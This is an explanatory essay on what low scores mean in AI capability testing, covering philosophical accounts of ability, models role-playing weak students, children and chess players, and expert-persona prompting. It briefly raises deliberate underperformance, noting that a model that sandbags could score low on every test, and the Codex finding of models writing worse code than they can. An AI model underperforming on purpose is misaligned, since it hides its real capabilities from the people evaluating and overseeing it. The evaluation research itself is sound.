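The test has limits, several of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves almost nothing irrelevant to vary. A test of behaviour also can't separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs, so they expect some cases to require looking inside the model. The test is also too easy to pass if it checks only the two kinds of change. A model that multiplies 23 by 34 instead of adding them would pass a test of addition, because its answer changes when a number changes and stays the same when the wording changes. The remedy is to look for inputs on which the rival explanations predict different outputs.

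### Applying the test to a weak student

Harding and Sharadin do not discuss characters, but their account extends naturally to the student who is bad at arithmetic. If the best explanation of the student's wrong answers is that the model was trying to imitate a weak student, they are not attempts to add. Step 4 discards them, so they don't count against the model, and it discards the student's correct answers for the same reason. The student prompt then provides no evidence about whether the model can add, and the tester has to rely on conditions in which the model does try to, such as those of the default assistant.

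Changing the description of the student is a better test of whether an answer is an imitation than changing the numbers or rewording the question. Suppose the student never carries, so the model answers 51 when asked for 27 + 34. The answer becomes 52 if the tester replaces 27 with 28, and stays at 51 if the tester rewords the question. A model that was trying to add and doing it badly could give the same results. But the student's skill at arithmetic doesn't affect the sum of 27 and 34, so a model that was adding should give the same answer for a weak student and a strong one. If changing the description changes the answer from 51 to 61, the output depended on the description.

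If used carelessly, this check can excuse real failures. Asking for step-by-step working doesn't change the sum either, and it may turn a wrong answer into a right one even though the original error could have been a failed attempt. But imitation and failed attempts should produce different patterns of errors over many items. If the model is imitating a character, its errors should follow the character's description. A student who can't carry should get 23 + 34 right and 27 + 34 wrong, while a student who has learned to carry should get both right. If the model is failing at the task, its errors should follow whatever is hard for that model, such as the number of digits, regardless of which character is speaking. A tester who writes down these predictions in advance, as the protocol requires, can't pick the more flattering explanation afterwards.

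### A model that never tries

A model that never tries is a harder case for the conditional analysis. Harding and Sharadin discuss hate speech, which models are much less likely to produce after reinforcement learning based on people's preferences. They give several reasons to think that the ability survives: this training changes the weights little compared with earlier training and penalises large departures from the original model, a little further training undoes its effect, and suitable prompts get around it.

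But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt, however clever, ever led the model to try. The model then seems to have lost the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and if so, the conditional analysis implies that it still has the ability. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether "it would succeed if it tried" has a definite truth value for such a model.

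The philosophers Roderick Chisholm (1964) and Keith Lehrer (1968) raised this objection against conditional accounts of human ability. Lehrer imagined a person so horrified by red sweets that they could not choose to take one. They would take one if they chose to, but as things are they can't.

Harding and Sharadin point to a repair by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), who say that an agent is able to do X if some action is practically available to it and it would typically do X by trying that action. For a model that only produces text, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. In the perfectly trained model, the probability of hate speech is negligible under every prompt, so the repaired account implies that the model has lost the ability to produce it.

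This makes ability a matter of degree. A model gives almost every string of text some probability, so someone has to decide how small is too small. The repair also seems to make copying count as adding again, which Harding and Sharadin don't discuss. Repeating a number from the prompt is an available action, and when the prompt contains the right sum, a model that tries to repeat the number will output the sum. To exclude copying, one would have to require more than the right number, for example that the model compute it from the two numbers in the question. Harding and Sharadin do allow success conditions on a model's internal processing as well as its output, but checking the internal processing requires access to the weights.

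### Whether abilities belong to characters

Milička and colleagues attribute abilities to characters rather than to models, so they reject the question that these accounts try to answer. They argue that the model has no agency and that researchers can probe it only through the characters it produces. In their view, saying that a model lacks an ability treats the model as a person. They prefer to say that the characters simulated with its help lack the ability.

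This works well as a rule for reporting results, since "GPT-4, playing a father without a calculator, got the sum wrong" is unlikely to mislead anyone about GPT-4. It is less convincing as an account of ability. People say that an enzyme can't digest a certain protein, or that warmer air can hold more moisture, without treating enzymes or air as persons. Harding and Sharadin cite examples like these to show that we can talk about what something is able to do without assuming it is an agent.

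Milička and colleagues also attribute abilities to the model itself. They hypothesize that models can simulate characters who lack abilities the models have, and they accept that no character can exceed the limits set by the model's architecture and training data. If every character a model can produce fails at long division, the natural explanation is a limit of the model itself.

Their premise about access has weakened too. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments on a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board rather than the real one. These experiments give evidence about what a model represents that doesn't depend on any character's skill.

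### The Codex definition

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) presents Codex, an OpenAI model trained to continue computer code. An appendix examines whether Codex writes worse code than it could, and for this the researchers needed a definition of capability. They reasoned that such a model is better described as trying to continue its prompt than as trying to help, so they expected it to follow confused code with more confused code, and insecure code with more insecure code, however well it could program.

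In one paper's definition, a model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. It is enough to show that someone can get the model to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used, or by another method that draws on existing abilities without adding new ones. It is also enough to show that the model can do a different task that requires the skill. The paper defines a model as misaligned if it doesn't give a user what they want, even though it is capable of recognising what they want and providing it.

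The researchers gave Codex prompts that put solved programming problems before a new one. Some prompts contained correct solutions, and others contained subtly buggy ones. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that the model was capable of better code than it wrote after buggy solutions, since the same model produced fewer bugs after correct ones.

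They considered another explanation: buggy prompts might be unfamiliar and reduce the model's performance, in which case it would not be capable of writing good code in that context. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code on which Codex trained contains many similar mistakes. If they are right, the buggy solutions work much like the student prompt, by making a poor programmer's work the more likely continuation. A larger model may be better at continuing in the same style as well as at programming.

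Unlike the existential account, this definition allows evidence from altered weights and from other tasks. It also excludes methods that add an ability, so it would rule out prompts that supply the sum. But to apply that exclusion, a tester must know whether a method brought out an existing ability or added a new one, which is often what is in dispute.

Inferring a simpler skill from success at a harder task is also difficult. A person doing long multiplication on paper has to add the partial products, but a model may reach the correct product another way. Nikankin and colleagues report evidence that language models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow heuristics, each covering certain numerical patterns, rather than with a general procedure. Inferring that a model can add because it can multiply therefore requires knowing something about how it multiplies.

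### Ability as a hidden trait

Psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, treats ability as a hidden quantity, as Fowler and colleagues do when they estimate aptitudes. Jo and Wilson compare several theories of this kind. Classical test theory, which underlies nearly all published benchmark averages, takes an observed score to be a true score plus random error, so that repeated testing converges on the true score. Item response theory also allows for the difficulty of each question. In a common version, a test-taker with ability c answers an item correctly with probability

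1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a is 1, a test-taker whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 has a 73% chance of success, and one whose ability falls short by 1 has a 27% chance.

Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, with several phrasings of the questions, and found that conclusions about a model's ability depend on the choice of theory. One Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks but received a lower ability estimate for the one with easier questions. Jo and Wilson also fitted two theories that divide ability into separate skills. In one, a lack of social reasoning was the only possible explanation for errors in recommending films. In the other, which also included world knowledge, more of the errors counted as missing knowledge, and the same answers produced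 markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the difficulty of test items independently of who answers them. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. They then had a language model rate 16,108 items on each demand, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. A puzzle about where someone with a false belief will look for an object might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

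Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's profile of 18 abilities from its success rate at each level of demand. If a model has an ability of 2 where an item demands 4, they can predict that it will fail and explain why. An average score doesn't allow this. For example, DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a competition mathematics benchmark doesn't indicate whether it will solve a particular easy or hard problem. The demand ratings gave better predictions than the other methods they tried, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

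Characters cause problems for all these methods, which assume that errors are random. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this assumption. Phrasing, sampling settings and context, including system prompts, can each shift a model's scores consistently in one direction. Running the student prompt a thousand times would therefore not average out the effect of the student. Knowing how hard the items are doesn't help much either. A faithful imitation of a weak student succeeds on easy items and fails on hard ones, which produces a low ability estimate under item response theory. That estimate describes the student well, but to estimate the model's own ability, the tester would have to include a term for the character, which means running the same items under other prompts too.

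### Ability and propensity

The student prompt changes the model's propensities, or what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish propensity from capability mathematically. In their framework, more ability always improves the chance of success, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong for the task. They imagine a system that prefers red objects and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference does.

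Each item therefore has a band of suitable values, from b₁ to b₂. Apart from some rescaling, the chance of success for a model whose tendency has strength u is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(b₂ − u)))

If the tendency can never be too strong, b₂ is infinite, the right-hand factor equals 1, and the formula becomes the one for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push four tendencies up or down in twelve models. In most cases, the measured tendency had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the level the prompt set. They then tested whether one of these, the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, helped predict which questions a model would get right. On a test where half the questions had no answer in the supplied text, adding ratings for this tendency to the 18 ability ratings improved the predictions by a little under 0.02 on average, on a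 scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain was similar on ordinary benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data, and negligible on those that were. These small improvements suggest that ability alone leaves out something that affects success.

In the score breakdown given earlier, t is a propensity and s measures ability. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting the propensity to try when people care how often a model will do something. On this view, the student prompt lowers the model's propensity to give correct sums without changing its ability to add. However, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not test prompts that ask for less skill. They used easy items to measure tendencies so that ability would not limit the scores.

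### One case that divides the accounts

When the default assistant adds correctly, most of these accounts agree that the model can add. They disagree when the student who never carries is the only character available. Suppose a developer trains a model to play this student so thoroughly that it gets every sum that needs carrying wrong, whatever the prompt. A short round of fine-tuning on conversations without arithmetic then raises its score on those sums to 98%. The accounts differ on whether the model could do those sums before the fine-tuning.

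| Account | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | No | It never succeeds under any prompt |
| Conditional | Unclear | If every output is imitation, there are no attempts to score |
| Conditional, with available actions | No | The right answers have negligible probability |
| Milička and colleagues | The student could not | The question should not be about the model |
| Codex definition | Yes | Light fine-tuning brought out the skill without teaching it |
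| Hidden trait | Its estimated ability is low | Its answers are those of someone who can't carry |

The Codex definition and the repaired conditional account differ partly on which weights to consider. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model, so its success doesn't make it true that the original could carry. But they accept that if very little fine-tuning is enough to produce a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. The evidence is strong in this example because the fine-tuning contained no arithmetic from which the model could have learned to carry. It supports saying that the skill was latent in the original weights, even though no user could have gotten a correct answer by prompting.

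## Judging whether a low score belongs to the character or to the model

The student who can't carry is an invented example, but researchers have asked real models to play children, pupils and weak chess players. Most wanted to know how faithful the imitation was. Their results also matter for interpreting low scores, because the more faithfully a model can play someone who lacks a skill, the less a tester can learn about the weights from a failure in that role.

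### Simulated children

Milička and colleagues ran 1,296 short conversations in which GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 played a child aged one to six. Each conversation contained one of two standard tests of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. In one, a puppet called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, his mother moves it to a drawer, and a parent asks the child where Maxi will look. The right answer is the cupboard. In the other, the child discovers that a candy box contains pencils and must say what a twin sister will think is inside. Real three-year-olds often fail the Maxi test, and most children reason correctly about such situations by about four and a half.

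The researchers prompted the child character in three ways. The first, a plain prompt, stated the child's age in one line. The second asked the model, as an expert in child development, to explain how children come to understand other minds, and then to continue the conversation. The third began with about 100 lines of real conversation from a research archive, involving a child of the right age, but never mentioned the age.

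Older simulated children generally answered more accurately. Their language also developed, mostly between the ages of one and two, and one simulated one-year-old answered the question about Maxi with "Cup-cup! Choco!" The six-year-olds did well, which shows that the model can pass both tests, so when the same model fails as a three-year-old, the failure belongs to the character.

Milička and colleagues separated wrong answers from irrelevant ones. They counted "drawer" as a failure to understand Maxi's belief, but not "I don't know!" or "in the kitchen", because a child who gives either of those answers may not have followed the story. Marking all three as wrong would mix two different inabilities in one score.

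The imitation was imperfect, since GPT-4 often answered the Maxi question correctly even when playing a one-year-old. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy came closer to rising with the character's age as expected. Milička and colleagues suspect that post-training on human preferences made GPT-4 too accurate. They could not test this, because GPT-4 was also the stronger model and OpenAI had not released its base version.

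Sometimes the model gave a right answer by failing to simulate a wrong one. In one conversation, the child says "Cupboard!", which is correct, but the model adds a note presenting this as a typical mistake, on the grounds that a two-year-old would not yet understand what Maxi believes.

### Simulated students who know too much

Education researchers who want simulated students for training teachers and testing tutoring software have met GPT-4's problem on a larger scale. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call it the competence paradox: a broadly capable model has to behave like a person who knows only part of the subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its mistakes tend to look like expert reasoning with a slip added. A real misconception should produce the same mistake on every problem where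 it applies and leave other problems unaffected. Their paper reports no experiments, but *StudentSim* (2026) cites studies that compared simulated students with real ones and found systematic mismatches in how many problems they solved and the kinds of error they made.

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) examined what happens when teachers talk to simulated students. One student, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so he thinks that 325 − 74 is 351. When a teacher asks how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325, Raphael should say 315, but the model gives the correct answer, 295. Xu and colleagues call this competence leakage, meaning that a character shows knowledge or skill it is supposed to lack.

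They studied 130 conversations containing 3,339 student utterances, in which human reviewers had marked 488 violations of the assigned profile. Every conversation was chosen because it contained at least one violation, so the figures can be used to compare kinds of violation but not to estimate how often simulated students break role in general. In some violations, the student knew too much about the subject, as with the apples. In others, the student showed too much insight into his own thinking, for example by volunteering that his mistake was subtracting the smaller digit each time. Together, these two kinds of over-competence made up about 79% of the violations in the subtraction lesson and 66% in a science lesson about identifying a mystery powder.

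In a first-grade lesson on addition, the figure was only 44%. The remaining violations in each lesson were either under-competence, where the student lacked knowledge that his profile included, or breaches that fitted neither description. For example, Raphael should say that 120 − 70 is 150, so answering "I don't know" is under-competence. A simulated student can therefore score lower than the role calls for, and that score reflects neither the model's skill nor the character's.

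Xu and colleagues then took cases of over-competence from the subtraction and science lessons and put the same questions to five model configurations, three times each. They varied how much of the conversation came first. For GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had produced the original violations, the new answer broke the profile this often:

| What came before the question | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
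|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The original conversation, pasted into the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The original conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the model writing the student's part | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Most of the other configurations showed a similar pattern. One reason may be that a teacher's follow-up questions push the model to be helpful, which conflicts with keeping the misconception. Earlier slips in the original conversation may also make another competent answer more likely, which would help explain why the rates were lower when the model wrote its own side. A model that stays in role for one question may leave it after several, so a tester who suspects that a role is masking a skill can learn something by continuing the conversation.

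More capable models generally broke the profile less often. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues included only questions that GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, which left out any that only another model would fail. This selection favours every other model over GPT-5.3-chat, including the stronger GPT-5.5, but it does not obviously favour GPT-5.5 over the weaker GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. More reasoning did not reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly less often on isolated questions, but more often when a conversation came first.

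### Predicting a student instead of playing one

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, compared simulated students with the records of real ones. They used one model, Qwen3.5-397B, throughout. In plain role-play, it answered as a student, with no information about which student. In a second version, it also received a profile based on that student's earlier answers. HACHIMI-II, their own method, asks the model to predict what the student will do. The following are average scores on the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with the students divided into thirds by their real scores:

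| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| Plain role-play | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Role-play with a profile | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| HACHIMI-II | 15% | 39% | 68% |

Plain role-play had no information to tell the students apart, but the version with a profile did and barely used it. On third-grade mathematics questions, the simulated scores were too low instead of too high. Real students averaged 83%, but role-play gave the weakest, middle and strongest thirds about 50% each. Jiang and colleagues describe both results as competence leakage. The term fits the Brazilian exam better than the mathematics questions, where the simulated pupils did worse than the real ones. In both cases, the model and the prompt determined the scores, and the student being simulated had little effect.

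The mathematics result also shows that a low score in a role can be misleading about the model's ability. Qwen3.5-397B's role-play scores alone would suggest that it gets half of third-grade mathematics wrong, but it scored 92% on the same questions when HACHIMI-II simulated the strongest third of the pupils.

HACHIMI-II works in four steps. The model first writes a third-person description of the student, based on past answers. Then it predicts how the student will handle the current question, including any likely error. A fixed set of rules turns that prediction into limits on the answer, such as a requirement to make one particular mistake. Finally, the model writes an answer within those limits.

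In one question, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The round trip takes 50 minutes, so the average speed is 12 metres a minute. When given a real student's record, the model predicted that he would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The student did get the question wrong, but the model answered 12 under every role-play method. According to Jiang and colleagues, the model has to suppress the correct method to play a weak student, but it can use that method to predict the student's mistake, because it has to identify where the student will depart from it.

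The third-person description is not enough by itself, though. The role-play version used the same description as its profile, and the weakest third still scored 78%. When Jiang and colleagues removed the step that predicts how the student will handle the question, HACHIMI-II's average on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%, while real students averaged 39%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from predicting the student's behaviour before writing the answer.

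Results from tutoring conversations were more mixed. On turns where the real student made a mistake, the role-play methods made none 82% to 93% of the time. HACHIMI-II made a mistake on 52% of these turns in one dataset and 76% in the other. But in the second dataset, about two-thirds of its mistakes came on turns where the real student had made none.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes answering as a person from predicting how people answer. It compared six pairs of base and post-trained models on an American opinion survey. The base models were better at answering as individuals, while the post-trained models were generally better at predicting the overall distribution of answers. The study measured opinions rather than skills, but it suggests why the default assistant may be poor at playing a character yet still useful for predicting people's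 answers.

Models can also fail at prediction. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models that solve problems well are still poor judges of which problems students find hard. Larger models tended to agree with one another rather than with the students. The study's prompts contained no examples of student work, whereas HACHIMI-II had 20 or 30 past answers from each student. A model may need such evidence to make good predictions about a particular person.

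### How much a failure in a weak role proves

If stronger models are better at staying in a weak role, a low score in such a role is less informative about the weights as models improve. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that they may be, as do those in *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The latter study gave 20 models detailed profiles of invented people and then set them everyday tasks, such as ordering dinner as a vegan without any reminder about diet. GPT-6 Astra acted in keeping with the profile on 82% of 2,460 tasks, compared with 60% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

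However, general strength doesn't explain everything. The top score, 85%, went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cost about a tenth as much per task as GPT-6 Astra. More than half of the tasks concerned interests such as food, sport and media, and only 22 concerned expertise. Ordering a vegan meal, for example, doesn't require a model to hold back a skill. Huang and colleagues describe errors that they attribute to a failure to suppress ability, such as when a model playing a primary-school pupil spontaneously solves a problem with formal algebra. They call this capability intrusion, but they don't report how often it occurs.

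Stronger models are not always better at playing less capable characters. GPT-4 was a less convincing one-year-old than GPT-3.5-turbo, and *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* found that even strong models could not suppress their knowledge when simulating struggling students. So it is safer to measure how well a particular model keeps a role than to infer it from the model's general strength.

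A character's failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks a skill when the model is more likely to stay in role. Suppose a tester doesn't know whether a model can do long division and asks it one question while it plays a pupil who can't. If the model lacks the skill, it will almost certainly fail. If it has the skill, it fails only when it stays in role, which happens with probability h. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks the skill by about 1/h. Starting from even odds, a failure raises the probability that it lacks the skill to 83% if h is 0.2, but only to 53% if h is 0.9.

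Asking a hundred questions may not help much, since repetition doesn't average out the effect of the role. A correct answer is much more informative than a wrong one, because a model that can't do long division is unlikely to guess the result. To estimate how often a role hides a skill the model has, the tester can choose a skill it clearly has, such as addition, and see how often it fails when playing a pupil who can't add.

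### Weak roles that nobody assigned

Most of the prompts in these experiments named the weak character, but a model can also infer one. Milička and colleagues' third type of prompt never gave the child's age, and GPT-3.5-turbo still produced answers that suited that age. The buggy code that made Codex write worse programs worked similarly. Chess lets researchers study this more closely, because players have numerical ratings and a computer can judge every move.

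Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models solely to predict the next character in text records of 16 million human chess games. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating the players' skill helps with prediction, though the models were not given their ratings. To check whether the larger model estimated skill, Karvonen trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

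The larger model won 69.6% of its games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish (counting draws as half). When each game began with 20 random moves, its win rate fell to 16.7%. Random moves look like terrible play, and the probe classified 99.4% of these games as the work of weak players, so the model may have been predicting more terrible play rather than failing to cope with strange positions.

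Karvonen tested this by changing the estimate of skill directly. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference to the model's activations while it played. Its win rate after random openings rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, which recovers about half of the loss. The same change raised the win rate in normal games only from 69.6% to 72.3%, so it helped mainly after random openings. Unfamiliar positions could account for the other half of the loss. Karvonen reports the best of several settings he tried, which may somewhat overstate the gain.

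A low score can also partly reflect the sampling settings, which determine how the software picks moves from the model's predictions. *Transcendence* (2024) examines whether a model trained only on games by players below a certain rating can play better than any of them. Its theory implies that this is impossible if the software draws moves exactly in proportion to the model's predictions, but possible if it strongly favours the likeliest moves and the training data comes from several players. This is plausibly because players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than a typical player's.

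In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what remains inside a model while it plays badly. They used Maia-2, which predicts the move a human chess player of a stated rating would make. They chose more than a million positions where it blunders when told the players are weak but finds the best move when told they are strong. Only the stated rating changes, while the position and the weights stay the same.

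Jiao and colleagues trained probes to detect 172 facts about a position, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the stated rating, and probes trained at one rating also worked well at the others. If the low rating removed knowledge, the probes should have been less accurate there. The model was blundering even though its activations contained information about the threat.

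Next, they retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move. In positions held back from training, this raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The new layer might have learned chess that the rest of the model lacked, so they also trained one using only activations from the highest rating. With that layer, the share at the lowest ratings was still 80.0%. This suggests that the activations that led to the blunders already contained most of the information needed to choose the better moves.

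The result supports Yuan and colleagues' claim that a model doesn't "unknow" things to play a novice, at least for Maia-2. Language models may work differently, as Jiao and colleagues acknowledge. The 172 facts they probed for describe only the current board, so the probes don't show that the model was looking several moves ahead. They also chose positions that Maia-2 handles correctly at high ratings, so the experiment doesn't test positions that it gets wrong at every rating.

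### What to do with a low score

Four checks can help a tester to decide what a low score means. Suppose a model playing Raphael scores badly on subtraction.

The first check is to give the same questions to a different character, as with the student who never carries. If the default assistant, or a pupil described as good at subtraction, does much better, the low score belonged to Raphael. If the score stays low, the model may lack the skill, or the prompts may share something that implies a weak speaker. A conversation full of earlier mistakes could do this, as the random openings did in chess, so the tester should repeat the check in a new conversation without poor examples.

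Next, the tester can ask about Raphael in the third person, using separate conversations to ask what he will write for 325 − 74 and what the correct answer is, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. If the model predicts 351 and gives 251 as correct, it can both subtract and describe the misconception. If it gives 251 but predicts the wrong mistake, it can subtract but describes Raphael's misconception inaccurately. If it gives 351 as the correct answer, the problem probably isn't limited to the role, especially if the default assistant makes the same error.

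A third check uses the probabilities that the model assigns to different answers, if the provider makes them available. Suppose that, while playing Raphael, the model gives 351 a probability of 75%, the correct answer, 251, a probability of 20%, and other wrong answers such as 241 almost nothing. The model seems to distinguish the correct answer from ordinary errors, even though it usually writes 351. The same check would show little on a question with two options, because the right answer always ranks first or second. If 251 is no more likely than 241, the model may still have the skill, since a perfect imitation of Raphael would give the same result. When the model writes out its working, the tester should look at the probabilities at the step where Raphael fails to borrow, because the error has already happened by the final answer. Someone with access to the weights can also train probes,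 as Jiao and colleagues did.

Finally, the tester can vary the format, for example by using a bare sum, a story about apples and a multiple-choice question. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 140 matched scenarios, both as a questionnaire and as a conversation. It passed 119 in one format and 120 in the other, but these similar totals hid 27 scenarios with different outcomes in the two formats. Chance explains some of this, since repeated runs of two other GPT-6 models on identical tasks agreed only 74% to 92% of the time. The tester should therefore run each format more than once. If the model consistently fails in one format and succeeds in the others, it has the skill, and the format is interfering with its performance or strengthening the role.

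If the score stays low across all the characters and formats tested, the case for a limit in the model is much stronger. It is stronger still if the errors depend on the difficulty of the sums rather than on the character's description. Even then, an untested character or format might produce a higher score, and a model that deliberately underperforms could score low on every test.

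## Searching for the prompt or character that performs best

When a model scores low in every role tried so far, an expert is the obvious role to try next. If playing a pupil who can't subtract lowers a model's score, playing a professor of mathematics might raise it. ChatGPT users adopted this idea early, and many still open their prompts with a line such as "You are an expert in chemistry". If such a line improves performance, the default assistant's score understates the model's capability, and anyone looking for the elicited maximum should start with characters.

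### Early support for expert roles

In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked Vicuna-13B, a small open model, which answers it would choose to MMLU's multiple-choice questions if it were a certain person. For a question on high-school computer science, that person might be an expert in that subject, in another technical subject, or in an unrelated field. The researchers took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. On average, the model scored highest when impersonating experts in the subject, then experts in neighbouring subjects, then experts in unrelated ones.

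The result shows that the named expertise affects performance, but not that it raises performance above the model's default. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas* that the study lacked a control with no persona. A model prompted to act as a historian may get a computing question wrong because it is imitating a historian well, so the gap between experts could come from the mismatched persona lowering performance.

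*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) did include that control. The researchers told ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, that it was an excellent mathematics teacher, or another character suited to the task. They sampled several replies accepting the role, chose the most immersive one, and placed it before every question. The role beat the plain question on 10 of 12 reasoning benchmarks and roughly matched it on the other two, where the plain score was already above 97%. These are six of the twelve, with accuracy in per cent:

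| Task | Plain question | "Think step by step" | Role | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 | 74.2 |
| Tracking a coin | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 | 99.6 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 | 56.7 |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 | 59.4 |
| Working out dates | 67.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 78.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 | 76.9 |

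The three largest gains came from getting ChatGPT to write out its working, which it did not do when given the plain question. Any prompt that made it do so helped a great deal on these tasks. The role added 41 points on average there, compared with about 3 on the nine benchmarks where ChatGPT already showed its working. Some of the roles also described a method. On the swapped-objects task, ChatGPT played a "recorder" who would write down the whole process, which is close to an instruction to reason step by step.

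That leaves AQuA, where step-by-step prompting did almost nothing and the teacher gained 10 points. So the role sometimes did more than trigger working.

### Larger tests

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) asked four families of models 2,410 factual questions, prompting them with 162 different roles. Adding a role did not improve accuracy over a prompt with no role, and the effect of any particular role was close to random.

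Roles do change what a model writes, but it is hard to predict which of them will improve it. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", to see how much variation comes from wording alone. Results varied more across personas than across paraphrases for all seven models and all five datasets.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the most careful of the accuracy studies, testing nine open-weight models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions. Some of the expert characters they prompted had a fixed description for each task, such as "expert in biology". For others, a separate model read each question and named a suitable expert at one of three levels of specificity, for example in mathematics, in real analysis, or in the properties of the ceiling function.

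On 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, the expert did not do significantly worse than no persona. Clear gains were much less common. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the best cases, improved on 37% of tasks when it played a moderately specialised expert. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks when it played a very narrow expert, and improved on half as many. Each step up in specialisation improved performance by an average of 0.8 percentage points across all the models and tasks.

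Irrelevant details had much larger effects. The researchers told the models, for example, that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green. The worst of these personas lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in some cases. Picking the worst of twelve names or six colours exaggerates the damage somewhat, but drops of that size are too large to be due to chance. Bigger models were no more robust. A tester who gives an invented expert a name and a biography therefore risks lowering accuracy by more than the expertise raises it.

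*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where another model marks replies to open-ended requests out of ten, expert roles raised the marks in five of the eight categories, including writing, information extraction (+0.65) and science (+0.60), and lowered them in mathematics, coding and the humanities.

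Hu and colleagues infer that personas help with what post-training teaches, such as tone and format, and interfere with recalling facts learned in pre-training. The MMLU results fit this pattern better than the MT-Bench results, where the differences are small given the number of questions. Qwen2.5 7B's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, for example, but the reported margins are 0.58 and 1.0. The six models they tested were also small, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

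### Answers that read as more expert

Studies of open-ended questions explain why many users believe that expert prompts work. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without 38 expert roles, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The overall averages barely differed, with 4.390 for no role and 4.382 for the best of the three ways of assigning one.

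Those averages combine two changes that nearly cancel. With the best role, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed (4.05 and 4.01). Roles did better on requests for advice, especially about medicine or psychology, and worse on requests to explain a concept. A reader who judges competence by how professional an answer sounds would conclude from the same transcripts that the role had made the model more capable.

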